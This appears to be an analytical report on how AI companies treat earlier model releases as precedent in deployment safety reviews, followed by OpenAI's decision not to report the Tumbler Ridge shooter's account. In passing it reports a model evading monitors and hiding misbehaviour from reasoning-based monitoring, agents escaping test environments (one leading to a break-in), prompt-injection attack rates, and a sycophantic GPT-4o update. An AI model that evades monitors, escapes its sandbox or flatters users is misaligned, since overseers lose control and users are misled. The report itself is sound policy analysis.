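These cases most resemble AI releases when a company judges a new model mainly against the previous one and the harm it fears is rare or slow to appear. A few months without incident are then weak evidence of safety, as a few safe shuttle landings were. The risk is greater if the new model can do things its predecessor couldn't. A company might have accepted a model's programming ability in one product and its internet access in another without ever testing the two together, just as DePuy combined familiar features in a hip implant that nobody had tested in a clinical trial.

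AI companies also have some advantages over the FDA and NASA. They can run the same test on an old and a new model thousands of times, whereas the shuttle flew 113 times in 22 years. This makes it practical to keep a fixed baseline and detect small changes, at least for dangers that the company knows how to test. A company can also withdraw a model that runs on its own servers, whereas "implanted body parts cannot be recalled as easily" (Ardaugh and colleagues, quoted by RAPS). It loses this advantage if it publishes the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, because other people can keep copies.

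In other respects a good record is less reassuring for AI than for machinery. People who want to misuse a model look for its weaknesses and tell each other what they find, whereas falling foam hits a shuttle's wing by chance. A model can therefore become more dangerous without changing. AI companies also have no records as thorough as the registers that tracked how patients with each type of hip fared over the years, which exposed the problems with the ASR. And while FDA is separate from the manufacturers whose comparisons it checks, an AI company often both chooses the earlier model and decides whether the new one is close enough to it.

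## Do earlier AI model releases set the standard for later ones?

When an AI company releases a major model, it usually publishes a system card, a safety report describing the tests it ran, the results and the safeguards it added. System cards are the best public record of deployment reviews, and many compare the new model with earlier ones. But companies write them to explain releases they have already approved, so the published reasons may not be the ones that led to approval.

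### How a deployment review works

A company reviews its most capable models under a published frontier safety framework, which sets out how to test the models and what safeguards each level of risk requires. Anthropic's is called the Responsible Scaling Policy, and OpenAI's is called the Preparedness Framework.

Staff first measure what the model can do in a few dangerous fields. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI self-improvement, or speeding up the development of further AI. Staff then compare the results with the framework's thresholds, which OpenAI calls High and Critical. A model is Critical in cybersecurity if, for example, it can find unknown flaws in many well-defended systems and build working attacks on them without human help (Constantin, *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk*, 2026).

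A model that crosses a threshold needs the safeguards for that level. Staff test the safeguards too, often by trying to trick the model into giving dangerous help, then judge how much risk remains. At OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group gives its view, but the company's leaders can override it. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a set of grades from a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, recommends removing that power.

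Earlier models often serve as the standard when no fixed threshold applies. A company may use them as a baseline, reuse their tests and safeguards, or cite them as evidence that a risk is acceptable. Fixed thresholds should prevent the drift that comes from comparing each model only with the last one, but the Future of Life Institute found that some frameworks lack numerical thresholds. Companies also test many things that the thresholds don't cover, such as how a model responds to a teenager with an eating disorder.

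### The previous model as a baseline

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra performed "on par with or better than GPT‑5.6 Sol", its predecessor, in tests of how safely it handles difficult requests. Other results are also comparisons. Attacks that hide instructions in text the model reads succeeded about 0.2% of the time, down from 3.8%. In a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks from inside the company, Astra received roughly half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol.

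OpenAI does not require a new model to be better in every respect. Astra was worse than Sol on monitorability, or how easily people or software can detect misbehaviour by reading the reasoning a model writes before it answers. When testers told Astra to evade OpenAI's monitors, it sometimes succeeded. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports this decline alongside the improvements and argues that Astra is still less likely than Sol to break safety restrictions. That may well be true, but if the software that counted misbehaviour relies on the model's written reasoning, a model that reveals less in its reasoning could be flagged less often without behaving any better.

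Astra also did slightly worse than Sol at refusing hateful requests that included images. OpenAI says the difference was not statistically significant, so it could be chance. A single result like this is no cause for alarm, but small declines can add up over several releases. A company would have to compare its newest model with a much older one to notice them.

Published system cards seldom let readers compare a new model with earlier ones. OpenAI warns that scores from earlier cards are generally not comparable with the latest ones, because the policies, test questions and grading software all change. It has also retired some tests because recent models nearly always pass them. This is sensible, since such tests can't reveal further improvement, but it ends the series of comparable scores. A company can restore the comparison by running an old model on the new test, as OpenAI does for its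 most recent models. For instance, when it published results for the smaller GPT-6 Sol and Luna, it added Astra's results on some revised alignment tests.

The choice of questions can also exaggerate the new model's improvement. OpenAI built its set of difficult requests around cases its existing models were not yet handling well, and it made one set of jailbreaks, prompts designed to get round a model's training, by attacking past GPT models. Suppose an old and a new model each mishandle 5% of all requests and fail independently. On a test made up entirely of the old model's failures, the old model scores 0% and the new one 95%, although they are equally safe. OpenAI acknowledges that the jailbreaks put its earlier models at a disadvantage. It also tested Astra against attackers that adapt to the model's answers, which is a fairer comparison, and Astra again did better than earlier models.

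### Reusing tests and safeguards

In June 2026 Anthropic released a single model under two names. Everyone could use Claude Fable 5, whose safeguards passed questions on some risky topics to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. A small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers got Claude Mythos 5, with some of the safeguards removed. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) says the company made the safeguards cautious so that it could release the model "both safely and quickly". The safeguards were triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions, sometimes by harmless requests.

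Later releases followed this arrangement. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published in September, introduces the two versions with the words "As with previous models in this class". Anthropic kept the arrangement in November, according to *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

Anthropic also reused particular safeguards. It judged that the 5.1 model could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training to make a known biological or chemical weapon. It thought, but was not certain, that the model could not replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one. It released Fable 5.1 "with the same biological safeguards we deployed with Claude Fable 5". Reusing safeguards saves work, and the company already knows how they perform with real users. But safeguards can change while keeping the same name, so "the same" safeguards can only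 be identified with a date. In *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, Constantin (2026) reported in August that Anthropic had cut Fable 5's biology blocks by about 85% because they were stopping too much harmless work, though Anthropic still blocked subjects such as virology and toxicology.

Anthropic allowed all users to search source code for vulnerabilities with Fable 5.1, as it already did with Claude Opus 5. Without its safeguards, Fable 5.1 substantially outperformed Opus 5 on almost all the cyber tests in the system card, so a permission given for one model carried over to a more capable one. Anthropic noted the similarity to Opus 5, but it may have had other reasons for the decision, such as the value of this work to defenders. It also set a wider safety margin for Fable 5.1's other cyber safeguards because the model was more capable.

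### Earlier releases as evidence that a risk is acceptable

Anthropic's review of Opus 5 in July 2026 came close to legal reasoning from precedent, because it compared the new model with an earlier one and found no relevant difference. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5 states that the model is not more capable overall than Fable 5. It also states that Anthropic had assessed Fable 5 as posing "very low alignment risk" (risk from the model itself acting against its developers' intentions), and that Opus 5 shows "no new concerning alignment properties".

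The argument is reasonable, but it depends on the rating of Fable 5. The table shows how Anthropic described alignment risk that summer.

| Date | Model | Anthropic's assessment of alignment risk |
|---|---|---|
| June 9 | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Very low |
| June 30 | Sonnet 5 | Very low, but higher than for earlier Sonnet models |
| July 24 | Opus 5 | Nothing new of concern, with Fable 5 cited as very low |
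| September 1 | Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 | Low |

The summary of the Fable 5 card originally rated the risk "low". Anthropic (2026) corrected this to "very low" on June 25 to match the main text. By September the company had raised its assessment from "very low" to "low" because new disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity tests had made it less certain. Less than six weeks earlier, it had cited the "very low" rating in support of Opus 5.

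Anthropic announced and explained this revision, so the standard did not drift. But when a company revises a decision it has used as a precedent, it should also re-examine the later decisions that relied on that precedent. Anthropic had an opportunity to do so in its August risk report, which covers several models at once.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Sonnet 5 acknowledges that the risk was higher than for previous Sonnet models, yet the label stayed at "very low". Broad categories like this are useful because they avoid false precision, but they also mean that risk can rise through several releases before the label changes.

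Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) uses precedent to support one of its central claims, that the company's models are very unlikely to have severe hidden faults that affect their behaviour everywhere. Experience with earlier Anthropic models is the first of four supporting arguments. The others concern how Anthropic trained the models, experiments with deliberately adversarial training, and direct tests of the models. Anthropic therefore has more evidence than NASA had when it counted safe shuttle landings. But the report also lists sudden changes in a model's abilities and tendencies with scale as a possibility. If such changes happen, experience with smaller models will be least informative about the larger models, for which it matters most.

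### Anthropic's decisions since Claude Opus 4

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) safeguards, which included filters to block help with biological, chemical and nuclear weapons and stronger security against theft of the model's weights. Earlier models had needed only the weaker ASL-2 safeguards. Anthropic's announcement, *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), described the change as a provisional precaution. The company had not established that Opus 4 was dangerous enough to require ASL-3, but it could not rule this out as it had for earlier models.

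Under its existing rule, Anthropic released Opus 4 with ASL-3 protections and gave a reason for treating it differently from earlier models. It relied on that decision when it released Opus 4.1 in August 2025, reasoning that the model had not changed enough to require a full new assessment, and kept ASL-3. It also used ASL-3 for Sonnet 4.5 in September and Opus 4.5 in November. But it released the smaller Haiku 4.5 under ASL-2, so the precedent did not apply automatically to every new model.

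The provisional safeguards thus became normal for Anthropic's strongest models. The later models were generally more capable than Opus 4, so a company assessing each one afresh would probably have chosen the same safeguards. This explains the pattern more simply than lock-in does.

In February 2026 Anthropic openly changed its rules, much as a court overrules a precedent. Earlier versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy had committed it to stop training or releasing more powerful models if it could not put the required safeguards in place. Version 3.0 dropped that unconditional commitment, separated what Anthropic would do on its own from what it thought the whole industry should do, and introduced regular risk reports. Anthropic argued that if careful developers stopped while less careful ones carried on, the world could end up less safe. The Future of Life Institute calls the change a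 "walk-back" and wants Anthropic to reverse it.

Later in 2026, Anthropic made several stricter decisions, including one about its threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. It reworded the threshold in the summer and announced the change in its August report. In September it still judged the risk to be low, because the 5.1 model remained well below its human researchers and was speeding up the company's work in line with existing trends. On November 10, it said in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models rather than on what current models had already done.

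Anthropic announced a rule change, and a different outcome followed within about three months. Outsiders don't know how Anthropic would have applied the old wording in November, so they can't tell how much of the difference came from the new wording and how much from faster progress. As in its decision about Opus 4, Anthropic acted before it had proof, but this similarity doesn't show that anyone at the company had the earlier decision in mind.

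Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, announced further measures on November 30. News reports often ran them together, but they apply at different stages of development:

- **Training.** Anthropic delayed the main training run of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. In the passage that StanislavKrym (2026) quotes in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, Amodei writes that the company had decided to require "a higher standard of alignment and security" than it had at the time. He adds that no safety or security incident had prompted the delay.
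- **General release.** Anthropic paused the release of new frontier models to the public until it could improve the filters that detect misuse. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, quotes Amodei's explanation that these were "not yet at the standard" that more capable models require.
- **Use inside the company.** Anthropic limited its own staff's use of one frontier model while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring.

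The decision on training explicitly raises a standard. The pause on releases is harder to classify, because Anthropic may have judged its filters by a stricter standard, or it may have kept the same standard and found that stronger models needed better filters to meet it. Anthropic did not assume in either decision that the filters or security it had accepted for the last model would be good enough for the next one.

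Some observers doubt that the training delay will set Anthropic back much. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post wondered whether the company had just finished a round of training and would use the time and computing power to refine the results, as it would have done anyway. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that Anthropic's shares rose by about 7% after the announcement, so investors evidently did not expect serious commercial damage. But Nolan also reports that the company was moving more than 100 employees from building models to safety and security work, in addition to dozens it had already moved, which suggests that the pause was not routine.

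It is also uncertain whether these decisions will bind Anthropic later. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls the company's voluntary actions "first steps" that he hopes to formalise over time. Until Anthropic formalises them, it can abandon them without amending any rule. Amodei says the company could extend the training delay if it is not satisfied with its progress by January, but outsiders can check that decision only if they know what standard the company is using.

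### OpenAI's decisions since GPT-2

OpenAI deliberately set a precedent in 2019 with GPT-2, a model that could write fairly convincing paragraphs. Worried that people would use it to produce disinformation and spam, the company first published only a small version. It released larger versions in May and August and the full model in November. By then it had found no strong evidence of misuse, and other developers had already released larger models. OpenAI kept to its schedule anyway, saying it wanted to give developers of future models a test case of a complete staged release.

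When OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020, it kept the model on its own servers and gave approved customers access. It justified this choice by citing its earlier worry about GPT-2, that misuse is hard to prevent once anyone can download a model. GPT-2 thus influenced the next release mainly through the problem it exposed, and OpenAI did not repeat its method of publishing one model size after another.

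In April 2025 OpenAI changed its Preparedness Framework so that it may adjust its own safeguard requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable protections. OpenAI must first confirm that real-world risks have changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and conclude that it will not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

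OpenAI announced this change of rule. Its argument has some force, because a safeguard on one model does less good if people can get the same dangerous help elsewhere. But if several companies adopt the same policy, and each allows itself to be only a little stricter than the least careful developer, a single reckless release could lower standards across the industry. The requirement to announce any adjustment would at least make any such decline visible.

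OpenAI used similar comparisons when it published the weights of its gpt-oss models in August 2025. Its researchers first trained the larger model to be as dangerous as they could in biology and cybersecurity. They found that it did worse than OpenAI's o3, which was below the High threshold, and that it added little to what other freely downloadable models could do. OpenAI cited both findings in support of the release. The comparison with o3 checks the model against a threshold, but the baseline set by other companies' models moves, because each new release raises the level that the next one can match without seeming to add risk.

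Within two weeks of adding the clause about rivals, OpenAI had a failure that led it to make another of its rules stricter. On April 25 it released an update that made GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, sycophantic. The model flattered users and encouraged their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later. It explained in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the update had done well in its standard tests and in trials with a small number of users. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update based on the other results.

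OpenAI then announced that it would block a launch over problems with a model's behaviour, such as deception or an unreliable personality, even if it could not measure them well and the other results looked good. This further rule change addressed a weakness of using the previous model as a baseline. Users in a short trial may prefer a more flattering model, so a comparison based on their reactions can make flattery look like an improvement.

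On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced that it "cannot rule out" that Astra had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. Constantin reported that the company was pausing some internal work on the model while it tightened security. OpenAI later confirmed in its system card that it had paused noncompliant work until that work could meet the new safeguards. It did not stop developing Astra altogether.

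The pause followed from an existing rule in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which requires safeguards for a Critical model even inside the company. Every previous OpenAI model had been at High or below in cybersecurity, so OpenAI was treating this model differently because it thought the model might differ in a relevant way. Recent incidents also contributed to the decision. Over three weeks that summer, OpenAI's agents had escaped their test environments at least three times, and one escape led to a break-in at the AI company Hugging Face. OpenAI says it introduced strict controls on training and testing after that incident, and strengthened them once it realised that Astra might be Critical. It also began to require alignment tests before its own staff could use such models.

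Constantin suggested that the Astra pause might be the first time a leading AI company had slowed down because of what its own model could do. GPT-2 is an earlier example if delaying a release counts, though the pause also affected work inside the company.

By September 1, OpenAI had concluded that Astra did meet the Critical threshold. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* says this required stronger safeguards before release. Two days later, OpenAI launched the model but restricted its most powerful cyber capabilities to a group of testers, as Fried (2026) reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber capabilities*. Like GPT-2's staged release, the launch gave some people more access than others, but the published reasons refer to the Preparedness Framework and the new safeguards. The safety overview doesn't cite rivals' releases as a reason either, so there is no sign that OpenAI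 used its April 2025 clause.

Approving Astra did not guarantee approval of its successor. Later in September, OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra because it "didn't quite meet the bar", according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. The rule announced after the GPT-4o rollback was meant to make such decisions possible, though the quoted phrase does not show that OpenAI was applying it. The company published a system card for the next version, GPT-6.2, on November 17.

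### Have the companies' commitments weakened?

The Future of Life Institute's July 2026 index found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped promises to pause on their own if their models approached dangerous limits. Some had made pausing depend on what competitors do. The reviewers called this a "moving goalpost" and thought it had undermined safety frameworks generally.

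For Anthropic and OpenAI, the published rules support this finding. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy removed an unconditional commitment, and OpenAI's clause gave the company a new reason to relax its safeguards. Both companies also stated their reasons, and their accounts of what changed mostly match the index. The dispute between them and the index is over whether a company that stops alone makes the world safer. If it doesn't, the old promises were a mistake, and keeping them for consistency would have prolonged that mistake. But a promise to pause is mainly useful when competitors are pressing ahead, and a company that drops it because they are gives people less reason to believe its next promise.

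The index gave Anthropic an overall grade of C+, the same as in the previous edition, while OpenAI fell from C+ to C. The Institute kept 35 of its 37 indicators from the previous edition, so the grades are a better guide to change over time than system cards, in which companies keep replacing the tests. The grades are still the judgments of seven experts, who could weight the evidence as they saw fit. The Institute also campaigns on these questions, and one of its indicators is whether a company endorsed an October 2025 statement on superintelligence that the Institute had organised.

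More importantly, the index considered evidence only up to June 3, 2026, so it doesn't cover the Astra pause, the decision to hold back GPT-6.1 or any of Anthropic's November measures. It recommended that OpenAI assess the risks of using a model internally before staff use it widely, and OpenAI introduced such a check for Astra that summer. But the events since June don't refute the finding about commitments, because a company can act more cautiously while promising less. Caution that no rule requires is also easier to abandon when competition intensifies.

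The index also describes how Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, which had all banned military uses of their models, gradually reversed course between 2024 and 2026. Each reversal may have made the next one easier to defend. But as with the appeals courts that agreed about the Coal Act, the sequence alone doesn't prove that any company followed another, because all four faced similar commercial and political pressures.

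Amodei hopes that one company's precedent can also raise standards at others. He writes that when Anthropic adopts a responsible practice, some people join because of it and tell the companies they turned down, which then become more interested in the practice. He bases this on his own experience of recruiting, but the mechanism is plausible, and it works in the opposite direction to the one in OpenAI's clause.

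An example can also set the standard too low. Amodei wants a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a company may use a significantly more powerful model to help develop the next one. Anthropic is trying a wait of 14 days. Lawmakers or competitors who later look for established industry practice may find the 14 days that a company has tried more persuasive than the 60 to 90 that its chief executive recommended.

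## Why would OpenAI now report an account it chose not to report in 2025?

AI companies publish long reports on the models they release but very little about the users they ban or report to the police. OpenAI has explained one such decision because the user later committed a mass killing. In June 2025, it banned a ChatGPT account over conversations about violence but did not tell the police. On February 10, 2026, the account's owner, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar, killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, six of them at the local secondary school, and then killed herself. Sixteen days later, OpenAI told the Canadian government that it would report the same account if it discovered it today.

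### The decision of June 2025

OpenAI's version of events comes mainly from a letter that Ann O'Leary (2026), its vice president of global policy, wrote to Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon. An automated system detected the account, and human reviewers then decided whether the user had broken OpenAI's usage policies and whether to refer her to the police. They banned the account but did not refer her because, according to O'Leary, they saw no "credible and imminent planning" that met the company's threshold.

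The Wall Street Journal's *OpenAI Employees Raised Alarms About Canada Shooting Suspect Months Ago* (2026) adds that over several days the user had described scenarios involving gun violence, and that about a dozen employees debated whether to act. The Journal relied partly on unnamed sources, but OpenAI has confirmed that it considered a referral. If so many employees had to debate the case, the criteria probably didn't settle it, and a different group might have decided the other way.

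OpenAI can reasonably require stronger evidence for a referral than for a ban. Someone it bans by mistake loses an account and can appeal, while someone it reports by mistake may have to explain themselves to the police. The dispute is over how much stronger the evidence should be.

### What OpenAI changed

The wording of the threshold has barely changed. In February, before O'Leary's letter, The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2026) reported that OpenAI's test was whether a case involves an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), a policy post from April 28, also refers to an "imminent and credible risk" of harm.

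OpenAI mainly changed what evidence can meet this threshold. O'Leary writes that OpenAI made its criteria more flexible because a user may pose a risk without discussing "the target, means, and timing" of an attack. For example, reviewers can now refer a user who spends several days describing shootings without naming a person, a weapon or a day, as well as a user who names all three.

OpenAI has not published the earlier criteria. The letter implies that they gave more weight to these three details, but not that a user had to supply all of them. The details resemble those in Facebook's old test for credible threats. Reviewers can easily apply such a checklist consistently, but it misses a dangerous person who is vague. More flexible criteria can catch that person, but they give reviewers more to disagree about.

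OpenAI also brought in mental health and behavioural experts to help assess difficult cases. They may notice warning signs that other reviewers miss, though expertise alone doesn't guarantee agreement, as Willner found at Facebook. As a further safeguard, according to the April post, trained reviewers first look at a flagged conversation in context, then escalate the most serious cases for deeper investigation, using "structured criteria" to assess risk. The post doesn't explain how these criteria leave room for the flexibility it also describes.

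### Which changes came before the shooting

According to O'Leary's letter, OpenAI revised its criteria before the shooting, so the shooting would not have prompted the change. BetaKit's *OpenAI sets new safety standards following Solomon meeting* instead describes the company as having tightened its protocols after the incident.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| June 2025 | OpenAI bans the account without telling the police |
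| "Several months" before the letter | OpenAI starts working with outside experts to refine its referral criteria |
| February 10, 2026 | The shooting |
| February 26, 2026 | O'Leary's letter says OpenAI would now refer the account |
| April 28, 2026 | OpenAI describes the more flexible criteria in a public post |

O'Leary wrote sixteen days after the shooting, so work that began several months before she wrote must have started before the shooting. She doesn't give a separate date for the more flexible criteria, and part of that change may have come later. She also promised further changes based on what happened in Tumbler Ridge.

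If the flexible criteria were already in force by February 10, then for a time OpenAI would have reported this account had it been new, but did not because reviewers had already closed the case. New criteria don't change an old decision unless somebody reviews it again. OpenAI also deserves more credit if it found the weakness in its criteria before anyone died, because it was then learning in the right way, even though it was too late for this case.

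The claim that OpenAI would now refer the account is hard to check, because people who know that the user went on to kill eight people will find the warning signs clearer than the original reviewers did. A fairer test would be to remove the identifying details, mix the file in with other old cases and give them all to reviewers who don't recognise it. O'Leary doesn't mention such a test.

### What the lawsuits allege

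The victims' lawyers explain the decision differently. Families of seven victims sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in April, and people who were present at the shooting filed thirty more complaints on September 2. According to *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026), their central allegation is that OpenAI's investigators judged the conversations a credible threat to real people and recommended telling the Royal Canadian Mounted Police. The new complaints allege that the company's global affairs team, led by the political strategist Chris Lehane, overruled the investigators to protect OpenAI's image. One complaint makes the claim about Lehane "on information and belief", meaning that the plaintiff believes it but does not claim to know it first-hand.

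Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, called it "absolutely false" that Lehane was involved in the original decision and denied that public relations played any part. He said the investigators and the legal department report to him and define the standards for referrals. In the remarks Bond quotes, Kwon doesn't say whether the investigators recommended a referral.

British Columbia's government filed its own lawsuit on September 21. Weichel (2026), in *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history*, reports that the province also accuses the company's leaders of rejecting a recommendation to refer the account. The province argues that one phone call to the RCMP could have prevented the shooting. This is possible, but it depends on what the police would have done with a report eight months before the attack.

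No court has yet decided whether these allegations are true. OpenAI has asked the court in California to dismiss dozens of the claims, arguing that British Columbia is the right place to try them. The RCMP (2026) said in July that its criminal investigation was still under way.

Whether the plaintiffs' account is correct affects which remedy would work, as well as who is to blame. If, as they say, the investigators already wanted to refer the user under the old criteria, the criteria were not the main obstacle, and making them more flexible would not stop an executive from overruling the next recommendation. If Kwon is right that the normal teams applied the normal standards, changing the standards is a more promising remedy.

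On December 3, a federal judge, Jacqueline Scott Corley, ordered the user's conversations with ChatGPT to be released on December 8, except for those about weapons and explosives. According to The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026), OpenAI had fought to keep the logs secret, and Corley found that it had not shown compelling reasons for doing so. Her ruling does not decide whether OpenAI was negligent. The logs should help outsiders judge how clear the warning was, but the court would need the staff's own messages and testimony to learn why they decided as they did.

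### When a referral may be the mistake

OpenAI could avoid more failures like this one by reporting many more people, but some of them would be harmless. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, describes what one referral led to in Brazil. OpenAI told the FBI about a 36-year-old farmer who had allegedly used ChatGPT over two months to discuss killing his eight-year-old son and attacking police officers. The FBI passed the information to Brazil's Ministry of Justice. Police held the man for 54 days, then released him on August 13 with an electronic tag and an order to stay away from his son.

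His lawyer denies that he is guilty and objects that OpenAI handed over the man's messages without ChatGPT's replies. The replies might show whether he was planning something, responding to a suggestion or writing fiction. In the Tumbler Ridge cases, Corley treated ChatGPT's responses as a central issue.

OpenAI linked to a news report of the Brazilian case as evidence that its referrals are disrupting violent plots. This referral may have done so, but neither the man's detention nor his release establishes whether he would have hurt anyone. A boy may be alive because of the referral if the accusation is accurate, but if it isn't, an innocent man spent almost eight weeks in custody and still can't see his son.

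Looser criteria can produce many more mistaken referrals, as an example with invented figures shows. Suppose OpenAI's staff review 10,000 accounts flagged for violence, and ten of the users would go on to attack someone.

| | Strict criteria | Looser criteria |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous users referred | 5 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Harmless users referred | 50 of 9,990 | 500 of 9,990 |
| Share of referrals that concern a dangerous user | 9% | 1.8% |

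The looser criteria lead to reports on four more dangerous users and 450 more harmless ones. Many people would accept this if a referral usually led to a short conversation with a police officer, but it would be much harder to defend if each referral meant weeks in jail. The right threshold depends partly on what the police do with the information, which OpenAI doesn't control and which varies between countries.

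Public pressure is likely to lower OpenAI's threshold for reporting accounts. A failure to report someone who then kills may make news worldwide, while often only the police and the person reported will know about a report on someone harmless. Even a successful referral can look like a false alarm, because the attack never happens.

Michael Geist, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, told BetaKit that lower, mandatory standards for reporting chatbot conversations could harm people's privacy, and that few would want Google to monitor their emails and report on them. The media commentator Amber Mac replied that the comparison fails because chatbots are designed to be agreeable and persuasive. Her point is a good reason to hold OpenAI responsible for what ChatGPT tells a violent user, but less clearly a reason to report more users.

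Geist's comparison also fits a general duty to monitor better than it fits the Tumbler Ridge decision. OpenAI was already scanning conversations, and its staff had already read this user's messages, so not reporting her did little to protect her privacy from the company. But to apply a lower threshold for reporting, staff would probably have to read more of other users' conversations, and users who feared a visit from the police might stop telling a chatbot about violent thoughts even when they wanted help with them.

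### More than 200 referrals, compared with what?

On October 30, OpenAI disclosed that it had made over 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September 2026, or more than two a day. Rijo points out that OpenAI gave no figure for any earlier quarter, so nobody outside the company can tell whether the new criteria increased the number. It also did not say how many conversations its staff had reviewed, which countries the referrals went to or how many led to arrests.

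The Brazilian case doesn't help explain the total. If police held the farmer continuously until August 13, they arrested him around June 20, so his referral came too early for OpenAI to have counted it.

OpenAI already publishes comparable figures for the requests it receives from governments. Its *Report on Government Requests for User Data* lists 75 requests for the content of users' conversations and other data in the second half of 2025, along with 10 emergency requests. Both numbers rose sharply in the first half of 2026, to 146 and 28, according to its *Trust & transparency* page. The page has no equivalent count of the users OpenAI reported for violence on its own initiative.

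An earlier count of referrals would help but wouldn't be enough. Referrals might rise because reviewers apply looser criteria, the software detects more conversations, or more people use ChatGPT. To separate these causes, a researcher would need to know how many accounts reached each stage of review.

### The same facts with a different outcome

If O'Leary is right, OpenAI would now refer an account on the same facts that led to no referral in June 2025. This most resembles overruling, because the company has openly said that it would no longer follow its earlier decision. It isn't strictly inconsistency, since the criteria changed in between, or drift, since OpenAI decided to change them. But OpenAI disclosed its new position only after the shooting, and reviewers may have been applying the new criteria for months before users or the police could know about them.

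The letter also gives an outcome without a full reason. In Horty's terms, the original reviewers seem to have ranked the absence of a stated plan above several days of violent scenarios, and OpenAI has now reversed that ranking. But O'Leary doesn't say what in this account would justify a referral today. It could be the length or detail of the conversations, or something the public hasn't seen. Outsiders therefore can't tell which other accounts OpenAI would now report.

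No public record shows whether the reviewers in June 2025 relied on earlier rulings. If they did, OpenAI may have made the same mistake about other users, but the mistake may have been isolated if they judged the case afresh. There is no public confirmation that OpenAI has reopened old cases under the new criteria, although Osman (2026) reports in *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons* that Solomon says Altman told him this was already happening.

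OpenAI could provide much better evidence without revealing anything that would help people avoid detection. It could publish how many accounts its staff reviewed, escalated, banned and referred each quarter, and when it changed its criteria. A sudden rise in the share of reviewed accounts it refers, just after a change, would suggest that the new criteria made a difference. A slow rise between changes might reflect drift or a different mix of cases.

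To tell these apart, OpenAI could have reviewers decide a fixed set of old cases at regular intervals, much as Pinterest uses its Golden Set. If reviewers worked separately and without seeing the original outcomes, the exercise would also measure how often they agree. The company would also need to follow up its decisions. It could ask the police how many referrals they considered justified, and check whether banned users it had not reported later appeared in news or court records. The second check would miss many cases, but it could reveal some errors like the one OpenAI made in 2025.

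Outsiders may get to examine some of this evidence. Solomon said in April that Canada's AI Safety Institute had gained access to all of OpenAI's protocols and was writing a report (Karadeglija, 2026, *AI safety institute looking at OpenAI protocols*). The protocols describe how reviewers are supposed to decide, so the institute would also need a sample of real cases to check whether reviewers follow them.

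OpenAI has promised to publish a Community Safety Report every six months, starting in early 2027, with anonymised examples and "relevant data". Rijo notes that it has not committed to particular measures. The first edition will cover July to December 2026, after OpenAI revised its criteria, so it can't show what difference the revision made unless the company adds figures from 2025. The examples could also be useful, especially if they include borderline users whom OpenAI decided not to report, with its reasons.

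## How do organisations forget the reasons for a decision, and how can they drop a bad one?

A company that reopens an old decision, as OpenAI did with the Tumbler Ridge account, needs to know the reasons for it. An organisation keeps this knowledge in its institutional memory, which consists of what its people remember, records such as rulings and meeting notes, and routines such as checklists, training courses and software settings.

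The reason for a decision is lost more easily than the decision itself. People who know the reason leave or forget it, records often give only the outcome, and routines usually preserve only the instruction. Levitt and March (1988) pointed out in *Organizational Learning* that routines can survive considerable turnover among the people who carry them out. In the phone-scam example, a new reviewer can learn to remove every post with a usable script, and do it correctly, without being told that the practice grew out of a series of exceptions to a more lenient ruling.

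A rule is awkward to change when nobody knows the reason for it. The English writer G. K. Chesterton advised reformers not to take down a fence across a road until they could say why someone had put it up. This is good advice when they can find out. Otherwise, a useless rule may stay in place indefinitely, or a manager may lose patience, remove a rule that was still needed, and discover its purpose too late.

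An organisation can quickly lose the reason for a decision if it exists only in people's memories. If a team's average stay is nine months, as Willner reported for Airbnb's contractors, and everyone is equally likely to leave in any given month, only about 7% of the team will still be there two years later. If five team members heard the reason for a ruling at a meeting, there is about a 30% chance that at least one of them will still be there after two years.

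### How quickly do organisations forget?

Most measurements of forgetting come from factories and shops, where researchers can infer it from costs. They start from the learning curve, the tendency for each unit to cost less as an organisation gains experience. To allow for forgetting, they let old experience count for less than new:

Kₜ = λKₜ₋₁ + qₜ

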